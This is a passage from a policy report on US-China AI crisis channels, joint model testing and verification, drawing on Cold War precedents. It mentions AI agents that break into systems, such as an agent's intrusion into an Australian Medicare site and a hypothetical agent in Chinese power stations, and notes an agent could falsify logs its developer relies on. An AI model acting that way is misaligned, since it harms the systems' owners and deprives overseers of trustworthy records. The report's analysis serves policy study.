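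The OECD also distinguishes incidents, in which AI has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. A model that had escaped from its developer but not yet hurt anyone would be only a hazard, so a channel limited to incidents would carry the warning too late. But a channel that included every hazard would be too broad. In *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026), the OECD classified news coverage of possible talks as a hazard because the articles described credible risks. That may be reasonable in a research database, but a duty officer needs a much narrower category.

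After Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incident notification, IAPS published a memo on how to start it quickly. *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification* recommends a standard text template, describes whom each side should notify, and gives examples of incidents that should activate the channel. By mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

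### Whether the channel can come first

Lee and Hedlin object that governments will have little to share through a channel, because AI companies in the United States and China don't currently give them the necessary information. They also doubt that the governments could assess it. The main US federal body for testing AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no equivalent body, and several ministries and agencies share the oversight of AI companies. Asia Society similarly warns that without capable agencies, an endorsement from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Triolo proposes that both governments first require companies to report serious incidents, and only then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

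The Medicare case supports this objection. News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what had happened and at least 29 more to send an email, and the Australian government took the last nine. A perfect channel could have saved only those nine days. A 72-hour reporting duty could have saved about 26 more, and the remaining time depended on how closely OpenAI watched its own agents.

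Karson and Koh reply that waiting for mature domestic reporting may take too long. The precedents partly support each side. The nuclear convention worked partly because countries with reactors already licensed and inspected them, so the regulator usually knew whom to ask. The health regulations came into force in 2007, before many countries could detect outbreaks reliably. Governments had until 2012 to build the necessary systems, and most missed the deadline. But the WHO had somebody to ask in Beijing on 1 January 2020, and it received an answer, though late and incomplete.

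Governments can also use a channel to ask questions. If the Chinese port's operator finds the agent before its American developer does, Beijing could ask Washington whose agent it is and how to stop it. For that, each country needs a contact who can reach the main AI companies and some assurance of a reply, but not a mature reporting law. In a voluntary channel, the two governments could at most promise to acknowledge each other's questions within a day. This would be worth having, given China's record with hotlines, but the promise might not hold during a serious dispute.

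The two kinds of work can also happen at the same time. Lee and Hedlin report that the Trump administration's "Super Intelligence Force" is developing ways for the government to receive reports of AI-related breaches and attacks, though it is not a regulator and others would have to make its recommendations binding. Some improvements need no new law or treaty. For example, a monitored address for urgent messages from AI companies and foreign governments could have saved Services Australia most of the day and a half that OpenAI's email sat unread.

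## Does routine technical work between rival states build trust that holds in a crisis?

Even a prompt and accurate warning is of little use if its recipients don't believe it. Supporters of technical cooperation hope to solve this problem in advance by having specialists from rival countries work together on something minor for several years. The specialists get to know each other, agree on common terms and see whether the other side keeps its promises. When a crisis comes, officials can ask them whom to call, what a message means and whether it is plausible.

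Trust built through technical work can rest on people, procedures or data. A Chinese engineer may trust an American engineer because they have worked together, but that trust is lost when either of them changes jobs. She may trust a procedure because the American duty office has always acknowledged messages within an hour, whoever was on shift. Or she may trust data because she can check it. If American officials send her the address of a computer running a dangerous AI agent, she can examine the traffic from that address without having to trust them.

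A record of kept promises is weaker evidence of good faith than it seems, because a government that planned to deceive its rival in a crisis would still have good reason to send its routine notices on time until then. The record mainly shows competence, which matters a great deal after an accident but helps little if the incident may be an attack.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1987 neither country had ratified it, because they could not agree on how to check compliance. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all held that distant instruments could not show for certain whether a Soviet test had exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

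The United States wanted to measure the size of explosions with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a coaxial cable into the ground alongside the bomb, and the explosion destroys the cable from the bottom up. Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time, explains in an interview for the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the speed at which the cable shortens gives the size of the explosion. The Soviet Union preferred to measure seismic waves from a distance, which did not require foreigners at its test site.

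In December 1987 the two governments agreed to let their scientists try out the methods, with each side measuring at least one explosion of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site. The teams set off the first in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. They then discussed the results, as the United States had said they would in an official statement (Reagan Library, 1988).

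The teams started in what the American negotiator C. Paul Robinson recalled as "an atmosphere of great distrust," and their agreement was nearly three inches thick, according to PONARS Eurasia's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation*. Much of the text guaranteed the safety of people working on the other side's territory. By the eve of the Nevada test, American participants were surprised at how well the teams cooperated. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set* gives the example of a Soviet invitation to bring an American drilling rig to Semipalatinsk.

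Some of the scientists later valued the personal contact more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. But the measurements had the more lasting effect. The treaty took effect in December 1990 with a new protocol that allowed each side to use the cable method at the other's larger tests, regardless of how well their scientists got along.

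### The weapons laboratories

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of the main American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other in February 1992. Their scientists began with physics, including joint experiments on very strong magnetic fields that continued for fifteen years. They later moved to more sensitive work, such as warhead safety and plutonium protection. Thousands of specialists took part, and the United States paid for most of the work. PONARS Eurasia argues that the early science built enough trust for the Russians to discuss the weaknesses of their facilities.

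In *Epilogue*, Hecker (2023) says this work played a critical part in keeping Russia's nuclear weapons safe after 1991. Nobody stole or sold one, and little nuclear material went missing. But Hecker helped start the cooperation, and it was not the only safeguard. Russia had its own guards and controls, and Washington was funding much larger security programmes.

The cooperation weakened well before it ended. In 2005 Russia chose not to extend the agreement on warhead safety. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments stopped authorising meetings between their weapons scientists. The Moscow Times (2016) reports that the US Energy Department barred Russians from its nuclear laboratories and Americans from travelling to Russia. According to Hecker (2016), work on securing nuclear material in Russia mostly ended in December 2014, and in autumn 2016 Moscow terminated a research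 agreement that the two governments had signed three years earlier.

Each government blamed the other. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) quotes a complaint from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, that the US Energy Department had cancelled nuclear security visits. Hecker explains that each side treated the work the other wanted as a favour. Washington was willing to continue security work but would not approve work on science and nuclear energy, and Moscow wanted the reverse.

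He also writes that the scientists' goodwill had survived. If so, it made little difference, because they could not meet without permission, which they had always accepted. Several participants on both sides said of their secrecy rules, "We always knew where the boundary was." Both governments had accepted the cooperation because the scientists were loyal, but that loyalty also allowed either government to end it.

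### Rules and meetings at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required captains to stay clear of each other's formations, not to aim weapons at passing ships in mock attacks, and to use agreed signals when they manoeuvred close together. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review them.

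The Incidents at Sea Agreement faced its first serious test in October 1973, when the United States and the Soviet Union supported opposite sides in an Arab–Israeli war. About 150 of their ships crowded into the Mediterranean. Soviet ships used American aircraft carriers as targets in attack drills, which was hard to reconcile with the agreement, but there was no serious collision and neither side opened fire. The agreement probably helped captains understand what the other side was doing, but it wasn't the only reason for the restraint, since both governments also badly wanted to avoid war with each other.

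The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Washington cut many other contacts. After a Soviet sentry shot and killed an American officer in East Germany in March 1985, the navies postponed that year's meeting, but the rules stayed in force.

The agreement could not settle a dispute over who was allowed to sail where. In February 1988, six months before the Nevada explosion, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed. Washington said its ships had a right to pass through. The two governments resolved the legal question with a joint statement in 1989.

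The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 1998, provided for regular meetings but contained no rules for ships or aircraft. Three years later, a collision between an American intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter killed the Chinese pilot. The American crew landed on the island of Hainan, where China held all 24 of them for 11 days while diplomats negotiated their release. Officials did not meet under the maritime agreement to discuss how to avoid another collision until September 2001, more than five months later.

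The US and Chinese defence ministries added rules for safe encounters in 2014, but these were voluntary. In December 2020, Chinese officers did not join a scheduled video meeting after a dispute over the agenda. China suspended the meetings for longer in 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

The Soviet Union and China had different interests in their agreements with the United States. The Soviet navy wanted to operate around the world as the American navy's equal, so it gained from rules that protected both, while China would rather see the American patrols end. The Soviet agreement also gave captains rules they could follow even in 1985, when the admirals did not meet. Chinese pilots had no comparable bilateral rules in 2001.

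### What the AI institutes have done together

The best-developed technical cooperation on AI, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes the United States but not China. It began with a statement by governments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that, after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

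The network has published three joint testing exercises. They were mainly meant to show the institutes how to test together, and the safety results were secondary.

| Exercise | Models and tasks | Main finding | Left unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | Small differences in method changed the scores | How much effort testers should put into raising a model's score |
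| February 2025, language part led by Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on harmful requests in ten languages | Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English | How to classify borderline answers, and when an AI model can grade them |
| July 2025, led by Singapore and Britain | AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity | Agents seemed less safe than the chat models in the previous exercise, though the two tests were not directly comparable | Which ambiguous tasks and actions count as harmful |

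The first exercise is the most instructive for rivals. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems. The model scored 96.4 per cent in the American test and 94.8 per cent in the British one, but initially 89.9 per cent in Singapore's. The institutes shared their code and output logs, and found they had set different limits on the length of answers and used software that extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

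Reading comprehension scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 per cent, partly because the Americans had spent more time improving their instructions to the model. Debugging could not remove this difference because it came from a choice of method. Friendly states would meet to discuss such a gap, but if Washington and Beijing got different results for the same model, each might suspect the other of hiding what the model could do.

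The second exercise required agreement on what a harmful answer looks like. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how institutes checked an AI grader's verdicts against those of human annotators in their own languages. They concluded that people were still needed, especially when a model gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions. But the annotators occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same case again.

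This problem grew when the institutes tested agents, because they had to judge a series of actions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreements over whether it is always unsafe to unblock a website or to send a doctor personal data that has not been anonymised. The AI graders disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language. There were also ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong file name in the instructions for one cybersecurity task, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

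Some members lacked the means to check the results. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded each institute's role and found that those leading an exercise always ran the models as well. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud for the third exercise, but there is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network has no Indian member. A country that contributes tasks but doesn't run them has to trust whoever does. Canada may accept that, but a rival state would probably insist on running the tests itself.

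The members have agreed on some general principles, such as setting clear objectives and describing methods well enough for others to repeat them. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists questions that were still open in February 2026, including how flexible report templates should be, what testers should keep secret and how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. In July the network completed its first document on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But the United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after it.

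### Unofficial talks and a standing dialogue

American and Chinese specialists meet, mostly in Track II dialogues. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Xiao, who works at the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the talks, writes that experts kept meeting despite growing tensions.

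The effect on governments is harder to establish. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the Brookings–Tsinghua talks helped prepare the official Geneva meeting of May 2024, but doesn't show how. In April 2026 three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), their account of the trip, describes it as preparation for serious dialogue. People who organise such talks tend to think they matter, so their accounts may overstate the effect.

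The best evidence that Track II contacts can help in a crisis is still an episode in autumn 2020, when participants told the Pentagon that China feared an American attack. They could help without settling anything, by learning what worried China and telling somebody who could call Beijing.

In a proposal published by IAPS, Godek and Elmgren call for routine, official technical contact through a standing dialogue. Participants would define types of AI incident, exchange information about risks and domestic rules, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives, covering civilian and military matters. The reviews could be especially useful because a first warning will often be incomplete or wrong, and officials need somewhere to correct it.

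The maritime talks that serve as the model have lasted for nearly three decades, with interruptions, which gives some support for holding regular talks with a narrow scope. But their record suggests that an AI dialogue should also produce rules that apply between meetings. For example, a duty to answer technical questions could stay in force while the dialogue was suspended.

### Whether the work creates the trust

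Technical cooperation may follow good relations instead of causing them. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls the Joint Verification Experiment "a product of the thaw" that began under Mikhail Gorbachev. The laboratories worked together when Moscow and Washington were on good terms and stopped when relations worsened. If so, the scientists did trust each other, but their trust had little influence on events.

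Unofficial work between American and Soviet scientists began before the official agreement, though. In October 1985, before Reagan and Gorbachev had met, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told an American colleague that Moscow might let foreigners install seismometers around its main test site. Cochran, who was then planning a similar project at an American environmental group, recounts this in a joint memoir. By September 1987, scientists from both countries were measuring chemical explosions together near Semipalatinsk, three months before their governments agreed on the nuclear experiment. Gorbachev still had to permit all this. But the navies' cooperation continued after the good relations of 1972 had ended, so a thaw seems necessary to start such work, though not always to continue it.

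Another objection is that governments often cut these contacts first. Cancelling a meeting of specialists shows displeasure, sacrifices little and angers few voters. Governments cut off the nuclear scientists in 2014 and the maritime talks in 2022. Personal contacts can also disappear without any quarrel. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after four days, according to Asia Society. A Chinese counterpart who had just arranged to work with him would have had to start again.

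Even if meetings are suspended, officials can keep using the agreed forms, shared definitions and tested measurement methods that the meetings produced. Politics can disrupt procedures too. Russia continued some of its missile notices after 2023 and stopped others. But procedures don't depend on particular people, and a government that abandons one has to break a rule or habit as well as cancel a meeting. For AI, this favours putting effort into written procedures and data that both sides can check, and treating friendships between specialists as a welcome extra.

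Finally, a network of mostly friendly governments may show little about rivals. Its members already share intelligence or do business on good terms, and none expects another to use a test result against it in a war. They could correct Singapore's mathematics score because they were willing to exchange code and logs. A rival might refuse to share these for fear of what they would reveal.

Even so, the exercises show that problems arise even between friendly institutes, which got different scores from the same model, disagreed about harmless-looking tasks and were misled by a wrong file name. American and Chinese testers would face the same problems while also suspecting each other, so they have more reason to practise. They could begin as the network did, with a public test and a model that anyone can download, which would reveal little about either country's most advanced systems. If their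 scores differed and one side refused to explain its method, the other would at least know not to rely on that side's figures in an emergency.

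## What can joint testing and crisis channels give away or make worse?

A joint test of a freely available AI model is fairly safe, because either government could study that model anyway. But the models most likely to cause a crisis are the newest ones, and some have never been released outside the company that made them. To test those together, each government would have to give its rival a close look at something it wants to protect. A crisis channel exposes less, although a badly worded message could worsen the dispute it was meant to calm.

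### What a test reveals

Testers look for ways to make a model misbehave. If American and Chinese testers find a type of request that gets past a model's safeguards, both governments know about the weakness before the developer has fixed it. Either government could use the weakness against a bank or hospital that relies on the model.

The testers' methods can be sensitive too. A model may fail at a task until somebody asks in the right way, so testers who want to know the worst it can do have to try hard to draw out its abilities. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the harmless example of telling a language model to "think step by step". Researchers found that this greatly improved performance on many tasks, and the instructions for some later models include the phrase. A laboratory that learned a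 similar technique in a joint test could use it to improve its own models.

The test questions themselves may be dangerous. A serious test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to cover the difficult parts of the work, so the questions would reveal those parts to a weapons programme. Bucknall and colleagues add that someone trying to build a model with a dangerous ability could use a numerical test of that ability to measure their progress.

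Test scores would also show how far ahead the leading country is. McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, puts the American lead at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. President Trump said in September 2026 that it was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News. Chinese laboratories might work faster once they knew what was possible. But revealing the lead might also help Washington in negotiations. McGuire argues that Beijing will negotiate seriously only if it believes the American lead is wide and growing, and a joint test could be a convincing way to show that.

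### Safer and riskier areas of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of technical cooperation between rivals. Cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other strategic technologies, or give a partner a chance to do harm. The table summarizes their reasoning about these risks in four areas of work.

| Area | Main risks | How to reduce them | Overall risk |
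|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | A country may push for rules that favour its own companies | Write down what both sides already know, and leave out national security details | Lower |
| Research on verification | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, and a partner may hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Develop the methods in public and pay outsiders to find flaws | Lower |
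| Shared infrastructure, such as testing software or computing power | A partner may tamper with it or use it to build dangerous systems | Share general testing software that reveals nothing about national systems | Higher |
| Evaluations of models | Partners may learn how to draw out abilities, see sensitive test material or compromise the models | Test for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers | Higher |

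These are informed judgements. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare the benefits of the four areas, and they don't advise against the two riskier ones. Risk can also vary widely within an area. A joint test of cyberattack skills could give away a lot, while one for biased answers gives away almost nothing. Agreeing on a definition of an incident, which the US–China channel still lacks, falls in one of the safer areas.

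More important topics for testing tend to be more sensitive. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a poll of seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China and six people who work on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. They rated 12 topics for the value of cooperation and the chance of progress. Threats from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons ranked near the top on the two measures combined. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The poll is tiny and relies heavily on Kimmel's own contacts, but it suggests that governments can't deal with the worst dangers if they discuss only harmless subjects.

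Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

AI safety is harder to separate from AI capability. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both safer and more useful. This is a problem for the proposal in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that both countries publish their latest research on alignment and control. The think tank argues that such techniques give no lasting advantage, and that keeping them secret makes somebody else more likely to build an uncontrollable system. This argument seems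 too broad for training methods, though it may well be right for tools that only monitor or contain a model.

### Safeguards and their limits

Governments could exchange methods without results. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests that American and Chinese officials discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave. They would withhold the prompts they use to extract sensitive data and any specialist knowledge of fields such as biology. Withholding the results would hide the size of the American lead. But some methods are more sensitive than the results, and without results neither side can tell whether the other's tests work.

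Another option is to run the test inside a secured computing environment. One side supplies the questions and the other supplies the model, and the machine releases only what both have agreed to share. Bucknall and colleagues report that early demonstrations suggest this can keep test data private. But somebody has to build and host the machine, and a rival would suspect a backdoor. These demonstrations also don't show that the system would withstand an attack by a national intelligence service.

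Even if the machine releases only a pass or a fail, repeated tests can reveal the score. A partner who may choose a new pass mark each time can halve the range of possible scores with every test, and so find any whole-number score from 0 to 100 in seven tests. To prevent this, the two sides would have to fix the pass mark and limit the number of attempts. A pass or fail also hides mistakes. When friendly institutes got different scores from the same model, they needed each other's code and logs to find out why.

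Singer also wants the US government to involve AI developers, because they know best what a disclosure would reveal. He notes that developers have their own interests. A company might call an embarrassing flaw a trade secret, for example, so the government needs experts who can challenge such claims.

### How a channel can escalate a dispute

To be useful, even a simple warning may have to describe the software flaw that an AI agent exploited, and the recipient could exploit the same flaw until everyone has installed a fix. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

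A government could also lie through a crisis channel. It might report a runaway agent that doesn't exist so that its rival disconnects an important network, or describe an attack as an accident to delay retaliation. An honest government can pass on false information too, because an agent may have falsified the logs its developer relies on. The recipient can check technical details, but this takes time, and a deceiver may want only a delay. Governments can already lie through their embassies, but a lie would be more convincing on a channel with a good record.

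A true warning can sound like a threat. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American AI agent has got into the control systems of several Chinese power stations and that its developer can't stop it. In calm times, Chinese officials would probably take this as an urgent request to act. During a confrontation over Taiwan, they might think Washington was reminding them that it could cut off their electricity. A fixed format would help because it leaves less room for tone. Including instructions for removing the agent would also help, because someone making a threat would be unlikely to provide them.

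A warning may also contain an admission. If Washington says that an American company's agent caused deaths in China, Beijing could publish the message or cite it to justify retaliation. American lawyers would foresee this and might delay the warning or make it vague. One of the most useful technical facts to share is whose model the agent runs on, and that is already most of an admission, so leaving attribution out of the channel, as Karson and Koh propose, would not solve the problem. The governments could agree beforehand that sending a warning does not mean accepting responsibility. This would make the lawyers' work easier but wouldn't do much to calm the public after a disaster.

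Finally, a channel can make silence look suspicious. Suppose officials in Beijing see a 30 per cent chance that a break-in was a deliberate American attack, and assume that an attacker would never send a warning. If they think an innocent American government would have sent one by now in 80 per cent of cases, silence raises their estimate to about 68 per cent. If they think it would have known enough to send one in 10 per cent of cases, the estimate rises only to about 32 per cent.

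These numbers are invented, but they show that the danger comes mainly from overestimating what the other side knows. OpenAI may have needed 54 days to discover its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare site, so a government can stay silent for weeks without hiding anything. Until the US and China define what counts as an incident for their channel, neither government can say when the other should have called.

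### Whether Beijing will ask for concessions

McGuire thinks the Chinese government wants AI talks mainly to get technology that would help it catch up. His evidence includes the official 2024 meeting in Geneva. The Americans sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared dangers, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about US export controls on AI chips. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* similarly reports that the Chinese side was led by the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not by the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance.

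If Washington wants a channel more than Beijing does, Beijing can demand a concession for joining and another each time it threatens to leave. Talks could also benefit Beijing without any formal concession. Kimmel describes a worry among hawks that long negotiations delay changes to the status quo, which often suits China. For example, an American president might postpone new chip controls to avoid spoiling the next meeting.

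Karson and Koh reply that the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equal danger, since neither can then use the channel as leverage. They see some signs of this in the reaction to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and worried both Chinese experts and the Trump administration. China Daily, a state newspaper, quotes a commentator named Teng as saying, "Cooperation is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection." Teng lists model safety testing among the suitable topics for cooperation.

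Experts disagree about whether chip controls should be part of the bargain. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a split between those who think a safety dialogue requires keeping or tightening the controls and those who think it requires loosening them. Singer would reject any "chips for safety" deal.

So far, Beijing has agreed to a crisis channel without a public US concession on chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the Americans kept export controls out of their September proposal, and China agreed to the channel within a week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, and Xi still met Trump three days later. This is mildly reassuring, but the channel was part of a summit package that also covered tariffs, so outsiders can't be sure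 that China got nothing for it. China's agreement to an unfinished, low-commitment channel is also weak evidence of what Beijing would want in return for joint testing.

### Whether talks will slow the leader or reassure falsely

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but opposes binding commitments, because other countries could catch up if the United States limits its own AI companies. The think tank warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both began with talks. The convention is an especially worrying precedent because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. On this view, a notification channel is harmless in itself but dangerous because officials may go on to negotiate binding commitments.

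But a notification channel does not require anyone to slow down, and a government that joins one can still refuse to sign anything else. Trump did roughly this when he agreed to the channel in September and told reporters the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

People who want limits on AI development have the opposite worry, that a channel will make leaders and the public feel safer while companies keep building systems that nobody can control. Statements from the Shenzhen summit in November partly support this worry. Trump said he and Xi both thought it was good to have safeguards, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Kimmel notes that even familiar words can mislead. When Xi calls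 for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting users, or protecting China's technology industry from foreigners.

A modest agreement doesn't always displace a more ambitious one. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both the hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests in the summer of 1963. But McGuire attributes both to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, so they don't show that a channel leads to limits. It would be sensible to say plainly that the channel is for reporting accidents and does nothing to prevent them.

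### Communication or constraint

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the dialogue be a regular exchange between technical experts, with no bargaining. It adopts what Sheehan (2026) calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would take the precautions it thinks wise for itself and tell the other about them. The model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the paper, the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each already supported the policy for its own reasons.

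MacCarthy and Schonander criticise Triolo and McGuire for expecting too much. Triolo hopes the dialogue could create a crisis mechanism with red lines covering AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by terrorists or criminals. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come eventually, but only after the two sides gradually rebuild a minimum of trust. They also present McGuire as wanting to negotiate limits on AI development. This simplifies his argument, because he thinks an effective agreement is unattainable now and wants a narrow dialogue while the United States tightens chip controls. He expects that an American lead of 18 to 24 months would frighten Beijing into accepting limits later, and that superior American AI would help Washington catch it cheating.

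For now, McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all recommend confining talks to safety and keeping export controls off the agenda. They disagree mainly about what could change Beijing's behaviour, since McGuire relies on pressure and the other two on growing familiarity. Pressure could make the channel less reliable, because a government that feels increasingly vulnerable is more likely to read a warning as a threat.

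The Center for American Progress doubts that there is time for either approach. It wants an "AI red phone" and a working group on how both countries could slow the most dangerous development if human control began to fail. It considers asking companies to police themselves, an idea Reuters reported Washington had floated, inadequate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", which the think tank sees as a reason for Washington to ask them.

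Beijing says it favours both cooperation and some control. In Shenzhen, Xi insisted on human control and told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks, according to Xinhua as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers read as a list of conditions for the talks, called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition and said American rules must first work on American companies. The Center for American Progress mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities.

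These positions fit both a sincere fear of losing control and an attempt to slow the leader. Washington could learn which is closer to the truth by asking Beijing to accept a limit on its own most capable models, but neither government can yet check whether the other is complying with such a limit.

### How the risks change with depth

The risks of leaks and sabotage grow as cooperation deepens, because each side gets more access to the other's systems. Beijing also has more bargaining power when Washington wants access to Chinese models as well as a crisis contact line. A country can avoid most of these risks by setting up only the contact line.

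However, a hotline carries the risks of deception, misread warnings and silence that looks suspicious from its first day. Some of these risks may shrink as cooperation deepens, since officers who have exchanged many routine messages are less likely to misread the next one. False reassurance becomes more dangerous as cooperation deepens. The public may trust a hotline too much, but a joint certificate from two rivals that a model had passed their tests would be far more persuasive, and far more harmful if it were wrong.

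The two governments can reduce misunderstandings without revealing much by agreeing on definitions and message formats, then practising with fictional incidents. Neither side has to give the other access to a secret model.

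## Why start research on treaty verification before there is a treaty?

Neither the United States nor China can yet check whether the other is keeping to a limit on its most capable AI models, which gives both a reason to refuse one. Verification methods take years to develop, and governments may be willing to sign a treaty only for a short time after a shock, so researchers could start before anyone negotiates a limit. The best precedent is the treaty that bans nuclear test explosions. Seismologists from rival countries had worked on its monitoring network for more than 17 years before talks on the treaty began.

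### Why the first test ban was partial

In July 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss how to detect secret nuclear tests. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that they saw little difficulty in detecting tests in the air or the ocean. But only seismic waves would reveal a deep underground test, and these could look like an earthquake's. Even a network of about 170 stations would have left some events unexplained, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites. The Soviet Union expected about 20 unexplained events a year and the United States about 100.

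Governments never built that network. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, explain that scientists could not yet verify an underground ban satisfactorily. The three powers moved their tests below ground, where the largest American explosion reached nearly five megatons. (All three authors worked on the test ban at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, so they are well informed but hardly neutral.)

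### The Group of Scientific Experts

After another meeting of experts in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working monitoring system. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its task was to specify a network of seismic stations, the links for exchanging their data and the centres that would analyse it. The group didn't have to decide whether governments should stop nuclear testing.

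Experts from 16 countries, including the United States, India, Egypt and Romania, came to the first session that August. The Soviet Union had joined by the fourth session, a year later, and China by 1986. More than 50 countries took part over the group's twenty years. The group worked by consensus, so any member could block a report.

The group presented its first design in March 1978. More than 50 observatories would send a short standard message about every seismic signal they detected, giving its arrival time, frequency and strength. If an event looked suspicious, a government could ask for the full recording. This suited the technology of the time, when stations sent messages by telex at about 80 bits per second. Ringdal and colleagues write that the design became the basis for the treaty's network, although the group did not foresee how fast computing would improve.

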